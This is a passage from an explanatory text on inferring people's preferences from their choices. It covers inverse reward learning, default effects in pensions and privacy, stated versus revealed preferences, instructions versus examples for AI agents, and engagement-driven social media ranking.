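The main condition is that the new behaviour must come from the same source as the training examples. This is reasonable for a robot arm. For Marta, we would need examples from people who face the same decision and make the same sorts of mistakes, and we would need to know what they really want. An experimenter can give people a goal by paying them, but payment can't create the kind of desire Marta may have for the sea. If we train software on choices about $2 cards, we have to assume that people choose a lifelong home in a similar way. If we instead ask people whether they regret staying and use their answers as labels, the software will learn any errors in those answers.

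### Choosing different surroundings

Researchers who assume a planner can learn a good deal about a person's preferences by changing the person's circumstances. Suppose Marta chooses noisily but is otherwise rational. Her refusals to leave the city don't show whether she loves it or just wants to be near her friends. If her friends move to the coast and she still refuses to leave, she probably loves the city.

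In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) use software to choose the environments in which to observe a person. The software first tries each available environment in turn to get a rough estimate of the rewards. It then picks the environment where the person's behaviour would most reduce the remaining uncertainty. In experiments, this method needed up to five times fewer demonstrations than others to learn rewards that predicted good behaviour in other environments. Earlier work had shown that two sufficiently different environments can be enough to learn such rewards.

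These results depend on knowing the planner. Villin and colleagues assume that the person's rewards are a weighted sum of features the software can observe, and that she behaves optimally apart from a known amount of noise. They show that if her behavior falls somewhat short of this, the extra error is proportional to the shortfall. This is more encouraging than Skalse and Abate's results, but it requires stronger assumptions. It wouldn't help with a perverse Marta, because she would choose perversely in every environment.

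### Acting before the question is settled

An observer may have to act while several explanations are still possible. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, point out that most methods pick one of the reward functions that fit the person's choices, more or less arbitrarily, and act as if it were true. They propose taking the action whose worst case under any of those reward functions is least bad.

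Suppose Marta's family has ruled out perversity and habit. Either she loves home or she wants the sea but is slow to act. The family can leave her alone, move her to the coast for good, or arrange a trial stay. With made-up figures, these are the losses compared with the best action:

| Action | If she loves home | If she wants the sea | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave her alone | 0 | 6 | 6 |
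| Move her for good | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Arrange a trial stay | 3 | 2 | 3 |

The trial stay is the best choice given what the family knows, although it would be second best if they knew what she wanted. The loss of 3 also measures how far the evidence falls short for this decision. If the family can't accept that loss, they need to learn more before acting.

Lazzati and Metelli note that when an observer has to report a single reward function, the safest one may be one that the evidence rules out. If the sea is worth either nothing or $1,000 a year to Marta, reporting $500 minimizes the largest possible error, even though that figure is certainly wrong.

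The method is only as good as the observer's initial list of explanations. If the family had to consider the possibilities that Marta is perverse or driven by habit as seriously as the others, and that she could have any values at all, Everitt's result would apply again and no action could guarantee a loss of less than half the maximum.

### Borrowed assumptions

Economists have long estimated people's preferences from sequences of choices, such as when to replace a car, using methods much like those of inverse reinforcement learning. Rawat and Rust compare the two fields and find that both usually assume people do what is best for them given their beliefs, and that even this assumption isn't enough to determine their preferences. Suppose Marta stays 90 per cent of the time and moves 10 per cent. We could set the reward for each action to the logarithm of how often she takes it, which gives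 −0.105 for staying and −2.303 for moving. With θ at 1, the noisy-choice formula turns these rewards back into 90 and 10 per cent. The same method can fit anyone's behaviour perfectly, but it only redescribes what they did.

To rule out such rewards, economists add assumptions. They may fix the reward for one action in every situation. Lee, Sudhir and Wang, for example, studied people who read fiction in instalments and set the reward for giving up the story at zero. Economists may also specify how rewards depend on a few quantities such as price, or assume that people's beliefs about the future match the facts. Rawat and Rust warn that a wrong assumption of this kind can go unnoticed, because the model may fit past choices perfectly and still predict badly when circumstances change. The best check is to test such predictions. Rawat and Rust cite studies in which a model fitted to one group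 correctly predicted how another group would respond to a new policy.

Sometimes we know what a person wants and can use their choices to infer their beliefs. A professional tennis player presumably wants to win, so researchers have used players' choice of where to serve to infer their beliefs about what works. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) illustrates the limits of this approach with a hypothetical AI system that chooses treatments, has a known goal, and always does what it believes is best. Two different beliefs about the role of blood pressure fit all its past choices, but lead to opposite choices for patients who also take a drug that fixes their blood pressure. Most of the work in Rawat and Rust's survey assumes people are rational, and they find relatively little on inferring the values of people who aren't.

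Assumptions can also come from the process behind a choice. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. She has a very strong hand, but Bob has been betting confidently. She calls his bet instead of folding. She may want the money and be calling because the odds favour her. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win, and be calling because his confidence suggests that he will. Calling makes sense for either goal, even though the goals are opposites. If we could look inside Alice and see her calculating from the cards, we would conclude that she wants the money. But we would first need further assumptions to tell which activity in her brain represents the cards and which represents Bob's manner.

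People often agree when they judge each other's values and mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people must share assumptions they didn't learn from observation alone, and suggest finding the smallest set that would be enough to tell values from mistakes. Agreement doesn't prove these assumptions right, since people also disagree about Allais's puzzle and can change their minds when they hear an argument. But almost everyone would reject the perverse Marta, and software could start from that shared judgment.

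It would be harder to agree on whether Marta loves home or is slow to act. The observer needs some idea of how strongly people in general cling to where they live, and could get one from the status quo weight, κ, of the staff at Ana's firm. If Marta is like them, and she turns down an offer so good that their κ couldn't explain the refusal, she probably loves home.

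## Recovering preferences from mixed evidence

Because Ana's firm had staff in both offices, an observer could tell a liking for one place from a reluctance to move. Researchers use the same idea when they suspect a frame, such as a default, is affecting people's choices. They change the frame and see how many choices change with it.

### Varying the default

Suppose a company wants to use its customers' data to target advertising. 40 per cent of customers share their data when they have to opt in, and 65 per cent share it when they have to opt out. If we took every choice at face value, we would conclude that most customers prefer privacy under the first policy and sharing under the second.

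Goldin and Reck (2018), in *Revealed Preference Analysis with Framing Effects*, use this example to show how much an observer can learn even if each customer chooses only once. Their method makes four assumptions:

1. The default doesn't affect which outcome a customer prefers, though it may make one option more trouble to choose.
2. The customers who face one default are like those who face the other, as they would be if chance decided who faced which.
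3. A customer who would make the same choice under both defaults prefers what she chooses.
4. If the default influences a customer at all, it pulls her towards the default option.

The 40 per cent who opt in are acting against the default, so they would also share their data if sharing were the default. The 35 per cent who opt out would likewise keep their data private under either policy. These consistent customers make up 75 per cent of the total, and 40/75, or 53 per cent, of them prefer sharing. The other 25 per cent accept whichever default they face, so their choices don't show what they want. The share of all customers who prefer sharing is therefore between 40 per cent, if none of this group does, and 65 per cent, if all of it does.

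We can treat Ana's colleagues the same way. Thirty per cent of the inland staff chose the coast, and 10 per cent of the coastal staff chose the inland city. So 40 per cent would choose the same office wherever they started, and three-quarters of them prefer the coast. But among the whole staff, the share who prefer the coast could be anywhere from 30 to 90 per cent. The formula for noisy choices gave a single figure of 66 per cent from the same data because it also assumed the same status quo weight, κ, in both directions.

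### When people resist defaults

Some customers may do the opposite of what the default encourages. A woman who is annoyed that the company presumed her consent might opt out, though she would have agreed if asked. Suppose 10 per cent of customers are like her. They are among both the 40 per cent who opt in under the opt-in policy and the 35 per cent who opt out under the opt-out policy. Removing them leaves 30 per cent who consistently share and 25 per cent who consistently don't, so about 55 per cent of consistent customers prefer sharing, rather than the 53 per cent estimated before. People who resist defaults add equally to both groups and pull the estimate towards one half, so 53 per cent is only a lower bound.

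The range for all customers widens much more. If as many as 35 per cent choose against the default, only 5 per cent choose consistently, and the choices of the rest don't show what they prefer. The share who prefer sharing could then be anything from 5 to 100 per cent. Goldin and Reck point out that one option could even get a majority under every default while most people prefer the other.

The assumption that consistent choices reveal true preferences can also fail. An employee with present bias may refuse to save for her pension whether or not saving is the default, because saving always leaves her with less to spend today. If this is a mistake, changing the default would not reveal it.

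### Who wants a pension?

Goldin and Reck applied their method to a large American health care and insurance firm that Brigitte Madrian and Dennis Shea had studied. In April 1998 the firm started to enrol new employees in its pension plan unless they opted out. Enrolment was 49.1 per cent among people hired under the old policy and 85.9 per cent among those hired under the new one. From these rates, Goldin and Reck calculated that 63.2 per cent of employees would make the same choice under either policy, and that 77.7 per cent of these preferred to enrol.

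Among all employees, the share who preferred to enrol was between 49.1 and 85.9 per cent. Narrowing this range means assuming something about the employees who followed the default:

| Assumption about employees who followed the default | Share of all employees who preferred to enrol |
|---|---|
| None | 49.1% to 85.9% |
| They were no keener to enrol than consistent employees | 49.1% to 77.7% |
| They had the same preferences as consistent employees of the same pay, age, sex and race | 75.0% |
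| They followed it because they had less at stake than similar employees | 69.2% |

The data give some support to the second row, because the groups of employees whom the default influenced most were also the least keen to enrol. But if some employees resisted defaults, we could say only that at least 35 per cent preferred to enrol.

Employees weren't randomly assigned to the old or new policy, but the two groups had similar pay, ages and backgrounds. A more serious worry is that new employees might take automatic enrolment as advice, so that the default could change what they want. Goldin and Reck reply that if employees saw the default contribution rate as advice, those hired under the old policy might have switched to it, but they didn't. This eases the worry, though someone who has already picked a rate may need advice less than someone in her first week.

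An observer can also narrow the range by weakening the default. Suppose the company in the privacy example simplifies its form, so that fewer customers accept a default just to save effort. In Goldin and Reck's invented figures, 45 per cent now opt in when the default is privacy and 50 per cent opt out when the default is sharing. So 95 per cent choose consistently, and between 45 and 50 per cent of all customers must prefer sharing. The simpler form made 20 per cent of customers consistent, and only a quarter of them prefer sharing. Most customers therefore want privacy, although most of those who had ignored the original default wanted to share. The observer has to assume that the new form changed only how easy it was to choose, not what customers wanted.

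### Using only choices that agree

In 2009 the economists Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel proposed the more cautious rule of inferring a preference only from choices that don't conflict. Ana chose the inland city over the coast and then the coast over the inland city, so under this rule her choices don't rank the two places, and the observer doesn't have to guess which choice was a mistake.

Goldin and Reck object that most records show each person under only one frame, so an observer can't tell whose choices would conflict. Their method avoids this problem by estimating how many people are consistent without identifying them. They also object that the cautious rule gives no information about the people whom the frame influences, who are the ones a new default would affect most. An observer who knew that everyone chose correctly under one frame could rely on that frame alone, but there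 is rarely reason to believe this about defaults.

Whether this omission is a fault depends on what a preference is. If people who follow the default have no preference until someone asks, there is nothing more to find, and 53 per cent is the right answer to the privacy question. Goldin and Reck mention a referendum as a case where this matters. Suppose that the wording of the question sways a quarter of voters, that 70 per cent of the others are in favour, and that the measure needs two-thirds of the vote. If officials give half the voters each wording, the yes vote will be 0.75 × 70 + 0.25 × 50, or 65 per cent, and the measure will fail because of voters whose answer depends on the wording.

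### Reading an accepted default

If no one rejects an option because it is the default, choosing against a default is better evidence of preference than accepting it. Everyone who opts in to sharing data then prefers to share. When people have to opt out instead, 65 per cent share. This includes the 40 per cent who would have shared anyway, so we can be sure only that at least 62 per cent of those who share (40 of 65) prefer to.

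Ordinary observers seem to make a similar allowance, but not always. Liu, McKenzie and Schachner, in *When Default Options Explain Away Preferences*, told 120 American adults about children choosing between broccoli and chocolate at school. A star marked the snack that the children's parents had picked as the default. Participants then rated each child's taste from 1 (likes broccoli a lot more) to 4 (likes chocolate a lot more):

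| | Broccoli was the default | Chocolate was the default |
|---|---|---|
| Child took broccoli | 2.05 | 1.43 |
| Child took chocolate | 3.84 | 3.87 |

Participants thought a child who took broccoli liked it less if her parents had picked it as the default, since she might just have been following their advice. They did not lower their estimate in the same way for a child who accepted chocolate. Liu and colleagues explain that a default weakens the evidence only when it offers another reason for the choice, and most children do not need a recommendation to eat chocolate. This explanation is sensible, but the chocolate ratings were so close to the top of the scale that there was little room for a difference.

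### Six ways to allow for mistakes

Defaults are one of several things that can lead people to choose against their interests. In *How Are Preferences Revealed?*, Beshears, Choi and colleagues (2008) also warn against taking choices at face value when the options are complex, when people have little experience with them, when someone is marketing them, or when costs and benefits come at different times. Saving for retirement can involve all of these. Beshears and colleagues describe six ways to estimate what people really prefer, and recommend combining them because each has weaknesses.

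In structural estimation, an economist builds a model that includes both preferences and biases, fits it to people's behaviour, and then removes the biases. Evans and colleagues did much the same with their donut eaters. The method takes a lot of work, and it gives wrong answers if the model describes the biases badly. The economist also can't tell from the data alone which parts of the model count as biases, so they have to add a principle, such as that people shouldn't care less about next year just because it is later.

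An employer can remove the default by requiring an active decision, where every new employee must say yes or no to the pension plan by a certain date. When one firm did this, enrolment was between the usual levels under opt-in and automatic enrolment, but closer to the latter. This is good evidence that many people who fail to opt in aren't expressing a wish to stay out. But a deadline can force people to answer before they know what they want, and an employee with present bias can still say no.

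Experienced people may choose better than beginners. New credit card holders pay about five times as much in fees as people who have held a card for at least four years, and paying a fee makes a person about a third less likely to pay the same kind of fee the next month. The beginners presumably didn't think paying late was worth $30. Relying on experienced people's choices works best when people face the same decision often and soon see the results, but most people get only one chance to save for their old age. Experience can also form a habit. Ruth has smoked for years, and her latest choice to smoke is no better evidence of what she wants than her first.

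Averaging many people's choices may cancel out random errors, but not errors that most people make in the same direction. Many American workers, for example, put too much of their pension in their employer's shares, which they rate on average as safer than a fund spread over many companies. And if some of Ana's colleagues love the sea and others hate it, their average choice won't match what any of them prefers.

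Beshears and colleagues think that self-reports also deserve some weight. In a survey published in 2002, about 70 per cent of American smokers said they wanted to quit, and 41 per cent had stopped for at least a day in the past year while trying to quit. But saying something takes little effort, and people may say what makes them look good. At one company, two-thirds of employees who answered a survey said they were saving too little. A third of these planned to save more within two months, but almost none did. Beshears and colleagues reply that people also act to impress others, so this is no reason to rely only on their behaviour. They suggest asking people how confident they are in a choice. In one experiment, people who picked cheap index funds were more confident than people who picked expensive ones, although all the funds tracked the same shares.

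Finally, an observer can use expert advice, or the choices people make after some training, as evidence of what people prefer. Evidence from training is most convincing when people are randomly assigned to it and it changes their choices. But a course may be little more than marketing, and experts can understand an investment without knowing what someone else wants from life. Ruth, for example, can learn from a doctor's choices what smoking does to people, but not how much those effects should matter to her.

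### Using words to compare people

Stated preferences can also be useful even when we don't take them literally. Suppose we want to know how many people would stop working if their health were poor. We could look at people who are already in poor health, but they may differ from everyone else in other ways. For example, people who dislike their jobs may also take less care of themselves.

*Combining stated and revealed preferences, matched and unmatched* (Méango, Henry and colleagues, 2025) uses people's answers to hypothetical questions to correct for hidden differences between them. The answers can be useful even if they are inaccurate. For example, someone who reports a 90 per cent chance of taking a job at any wage clearly differs from someone who reports 90 per cent at a high wage and 10 per cent at a low one, even if both exaggerate. The researchers therefore ask people in advance what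 they would do in good and in poor health, and later compare the actions of people who gave the same answers.

With invented figures, the results might look like this:

| Answer about working in poor health | Share of everyone | Share of people in poor health | Out of work, among those in poor health |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I would probably carry on" | 50% | 20% | 30% |
| "I would probably stop" | 50% | 80% | 60% |

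Among people in poor health, 54 per cent (0.2 × 30 + 0.8 × 60) are out of work. But this group has a larger share of people who were always likely to stop working than the population as a whole. If everybody were in poor health, 45 per cent (0.5 × 30 + 0.5 × 60) would be out of work.

This calculation needs matched data, which record both the answers and the later choices of the same people. Often the answers come from one survey and the choices from another. We would then know that, among people in poor health, 54 per cent were out of work and 20 per cent had expected to carry on working, but not how many were in both groups. The corrected figure would lie between about 34 per cent, if none of those who expected to carry on had stopped, and about 71 per cent, if all of them had.

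Méango and colleagues tried the method on an American survey. In 2016 the survey asked people under 65 how likely they were to be working in two years if they were in good health and if they were in poor health, and in 2018 it recorded what had happened. People's predictions implied that poor health would raise their chance of being out of work by about 24 percentage points. Their actual choices implied a smaller effect, especially for those close to retirement age, and the combined estimates were close to those from actual choices. People seem to have overestimated how much poor health would affect them, and this seems to explain more of the gap than hidden differences between healthy and unhealthy people do. This conclusion depends on the assumption that people who give the same answers are alike in every hidden way that affects both their health and their work. Even if that holds, the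 method predicts what people would do, which may not be what they would endorse.

### Trusting a person's reasons

People's reasons may be more useful than their predictions for working out what they value. In *Value Preferences Estimation and Disambiguation in Hybrid Participatory Systems*, Liscio, Siebert and colleagues (2024) studied a 2020 survey about energy policy in the Dutch municipality of Súdwest-Fryslân. The 1,376 participants divided 100 points among six options, such as having the municipality take the lead or leaving things to the market. They could also explain their choices, and 876 did so at least once.

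The researchers wanted to rank five values for each person, including low costs, care for the landscape and residents' freedom to decide for themselves. Their simplest method used only the points each person gave to policy options. Suppose a resident gives 60 points to an option that would keep costs low and let residents decide, and 40 points to one that would only keep costs low. Cost gets 100 points and freedom to decide gets 60, so she seems to care more about cost. But if she writes that she supports the first option because residents should be in charge, a second method stops counting cost as a reason for that option. Cost then falls to 40 points and ranks below freedom to decide, which still has 60.

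This rule comes from the philosopher Samuel Scheffler's view that valuing something partly means treating it as a reason when deciding what to do. If a value influenced the resident's choice, she should mention it when she explains that choice.

To test the methods, two people who knew the survey read participants' points and explanations and judged which of two values mattered more to each participant. Where the judges agreed, a method that gave priority to the explanations matched them 2.64 times as often as the method that used only points. A method that ignored the points and counted only the values participants mentioned did almost as well.

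This evidence is weaker than it looks. The judges agreed on only 122 of the 269 comparisons they both made, and nobody asked the participants. The judges had also read the explanations, so they may have made the same assumption as the method they were testing. The method that used only points was a poor baseline because it treated low cost as relevant to all six options. It therefore ranked cost first, or tied for first, for everyone, whatever they chose.

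People's explanations can also be unreliable. A resident who opposes wind turbines because they would spoil her view may write about public money instead. Liscio and colleagues suggest showing people the conflict and letting them correct the interpretation, change their choice or explain further. They tested part of this idea in a simulation where software asked first about the explanations of people whose points and reasons conflicted most. This did about as well as asking people at random.

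### Instructions or examples

People who use software to act for them face a practical version of this problem, since they can either tell it what they want or show it what they have chosen before. Ellis and Huang (2026), in *Should I State or Should I Show?*, compared the two with 267 American adults. Each person first made 13 choices between pairs of lotteries, then wrote instructions for an AI system that would choose lotteries for them. Later they made 13 new choices. The researchers gave one copy of the system the person's earlier choices and another copy the instructions, and checked how often each predicted the new choices:

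| What the AI system had | New choices it predicted |
|---|---|
| Nothing about the person | 65% |
| The person's written instructions | 71% |
| The person's 13 earlier choices | 74% |

The advantage of choices over instructions was small but statistically significant. As few as two difficult earlier choices could predict as well as the instructions. Two easy choices were less useful, presumably because nearly everyone makes them the same way.

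Instructions that an AI system wrote from the person's 13 choices predicted 73 per cent of the new ones, so putting preferences into words was not itself the problem. These instructions were about six times as long as the human ones and mentioned a lottery's expected value much more often, while people tended to write about the highest prize. Choices predicted better for 46 per cent of people and instructions for 28 per cent, with a tie for the rest. When people had to pick one of the two copies to act for them, 56 per cent of those for whom it mattered picked the more accurate one, which was not significantly better than chance.

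The experiment judged accuracy by people's later choices, so it can't show that choices are the better guide to what people value. If someone makes the same mistake every time, her past choices will predict the next mistake well. Suppose Savage had taken part, with Allais's gambles among the lotteries, and had written instructions to ignore tickets that pay the same either way. If he had then slipped back into his first pattern of choices, Ellis and Huang would have scored his instructions as inaccurate, even though the instructions described what he wanted to do. Similarly, a record of Ruth's last 13 days would predict whether she smokes tomorrow better than her wish to quit would.

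People who showed more Allais-type patterns like Savage's were harder to predict, and more so from their instructions than from their earlier choices. Ellis and Huang suggest that these people have more complicated preferences, which are harder to put into words. Some of them may also have described a rule they believed in but didn't follow. The researchers accept that a person's true preference may be unclear when her words and choices differ, for instance because of present bias.

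When the two copies disagreed, the researchers gave another copy both the choices and the instructions. Anthropic's Claude gave an answer that matched the instructions in 67 per cent of these cases, and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 did so in 49 per cent. Software that has both kinds of evidence will give one more weight than the other, even if nobody has considered how much more.

### What people click and what they want to see

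Social media companies see far more of people's choices than any experimenter does, and mostly use them to rank posts by how likely a user is to react. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, compare such a company to a party host who sees a guest finish a bowl of potato chips. The host may infer that the guest wants more and kindly refill the bowl, while the guest is hoping someone will take it away. If the bowl had held salad, the host would probably be right that the guest wanted more.

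In their model, a user has an impulsive side and a thoughtful side. After some videos, the impulsive side moves straight on to the next one. After the others, the thoughtful side decides whether to stay. Suppose a video is worth 2 units to a user while she still wants to watch, and nothing after that, and that each video takes up time worth 1 unit to her. With invented figures, four feeds might compare like this:

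| Feed | Videos she wants | Further videos she watches on impulse | Total watched | Net benefit to her |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 10 | 1 | 11 | 9 |
| More satisfying | 18 | 1 | 19 | 17 |
| More compulsive | 10 | 9 | 19 | 1 |
| Even more compulsive | 10 | 19 | 29 | −9 |

A company that measures only how many videos a user watches can't distinguish between two feeds that she watches equally, even if one is far better for her. If it keeps making the feed more compulsive, she will watch more until the net benefit is negative. Then her thoughtful side will decide not to visit at all, and the company will suddenly lose one of its keenest users. Kleinberg and colleagues show that this can happen even when the company wants to make users happy, if it relies on their behaviour to judge what they want. They assume that the thoughtful side's preferences are the true ones, which not everyone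 would accept.

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, checked whether this gap exists on Twitter (now X). In February 2023 they collected the first ten posts that Twitter's ranking would have shown each of 806 users, and the ten newest posts from accounts the user followed. They then asked users whether they wanted to see posts like each one. Users were slightly more positive about the ranked posts overall, but less positive about the ranked political posts than about the newest political posts. The ranked political posts were also angrier and more hostile to the other side. Twitter's own tests had found that the ranking made people spend more time on the site.

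Milli and colleagues also worked out what each user would have seen if the site had shown the ten posts she said she most wanted, from about twenty. The political posts in this feed were less angry and hostile, but mainly because it left out posts from the other side. Posts attacking the user's own side became rarer, while those attacking the other side stayed about as common. So a feed that follows people's stated wishes may show them fewer posts that provoke them, but also fewer that might challenge them. The result could be different with more posts to choose from.

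Some of a person's behaviour on a site can match their stated values better than the rest. *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) compared the values that 715 American users of X said they held, such as tradition or caring for others, with the values expressed in posts. The accounts people followed tended to match their values (average correlation 0.30), while the posts that the ranking promoted tended to go against them (−0.15). People's likes and reposts matched their values fairly well, but their replies matched much less, and the correlation for Democrats' replies was slightly negative.

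The obvious explanation is that people reply to argue. Epstein and colleagues note that X's ranking can give a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like, so X may show people more of what they object to. Like someone who refuses to pay for a lake because she objects to the survey, a person who writes an angry reply is telling us something, but not that she enjoyed the post. The study didn't test this mechanism directly, and its evidence about individual reactions comes from only 149 people. Still, following, liking and replying seem to reveal different preferences, so it would be a mistake to treat them as evidence of a single one.

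In *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026) asked 20 young adults to explain this gap in their own behaviour. The participants said they wanted reliable news but often engaged with unreliable posts, which they blamed on the site's ranking. This is partly fair, since people can only choose from what a site shows them, but it is also a convenient excuse. The researchers selected participants who showed a gap, so the study doesn't measure how common it is.

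Other researchers have begun to change what people see. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2026) tested rankings designed to reduce polarisation. Overall, people spent less time on Facebook and Reddit with these rankings, but more time on X. The increase suggests that X's usual ranking was not the best at holding people's attention, since any change to the best ranking should have reduced the time they spent there. But spending more time on X doesn't prove that people liked the new feeds better, as the potato chip example shows.

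A trial tested *Compass* (2026), a system that asks people to reflect on what they want while they are scrolling. About 49 per cent of what Compass users saw matched what they had said they wanted more of, compared with 20 per cent for people who had to leave the feed to change their settings. Compass users also spent 59 per cent of their viewing time on such content, compared with 21 per cent for the other group. So at least some of the gap between what people say they want and what they view comes from what the feed shows them. However, the system made no significant difference to how much unwanted content people saw, or to whether they thought they had spent their time well.

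How someone asks also seems to matter. In *Social Media Feed Elicitation* (2026), people compared an ordinary feed with one based on what they had said they wanted. Those interviewed about their wishes preferred the new feed 48 per cent of the time and the ordinary one 29 per cent. Those who had described their wishes in a more structured way, without an interview, were almost evenly split, at 33 to 28 per cent. Like the people who wrote instructions about lotteries, this second group may have known more about what they wanted than they managed to write down. Here, though, the feeds were rated by the people who used them, so a habit of clicking on things they regretted couldn't raise a feed's score.
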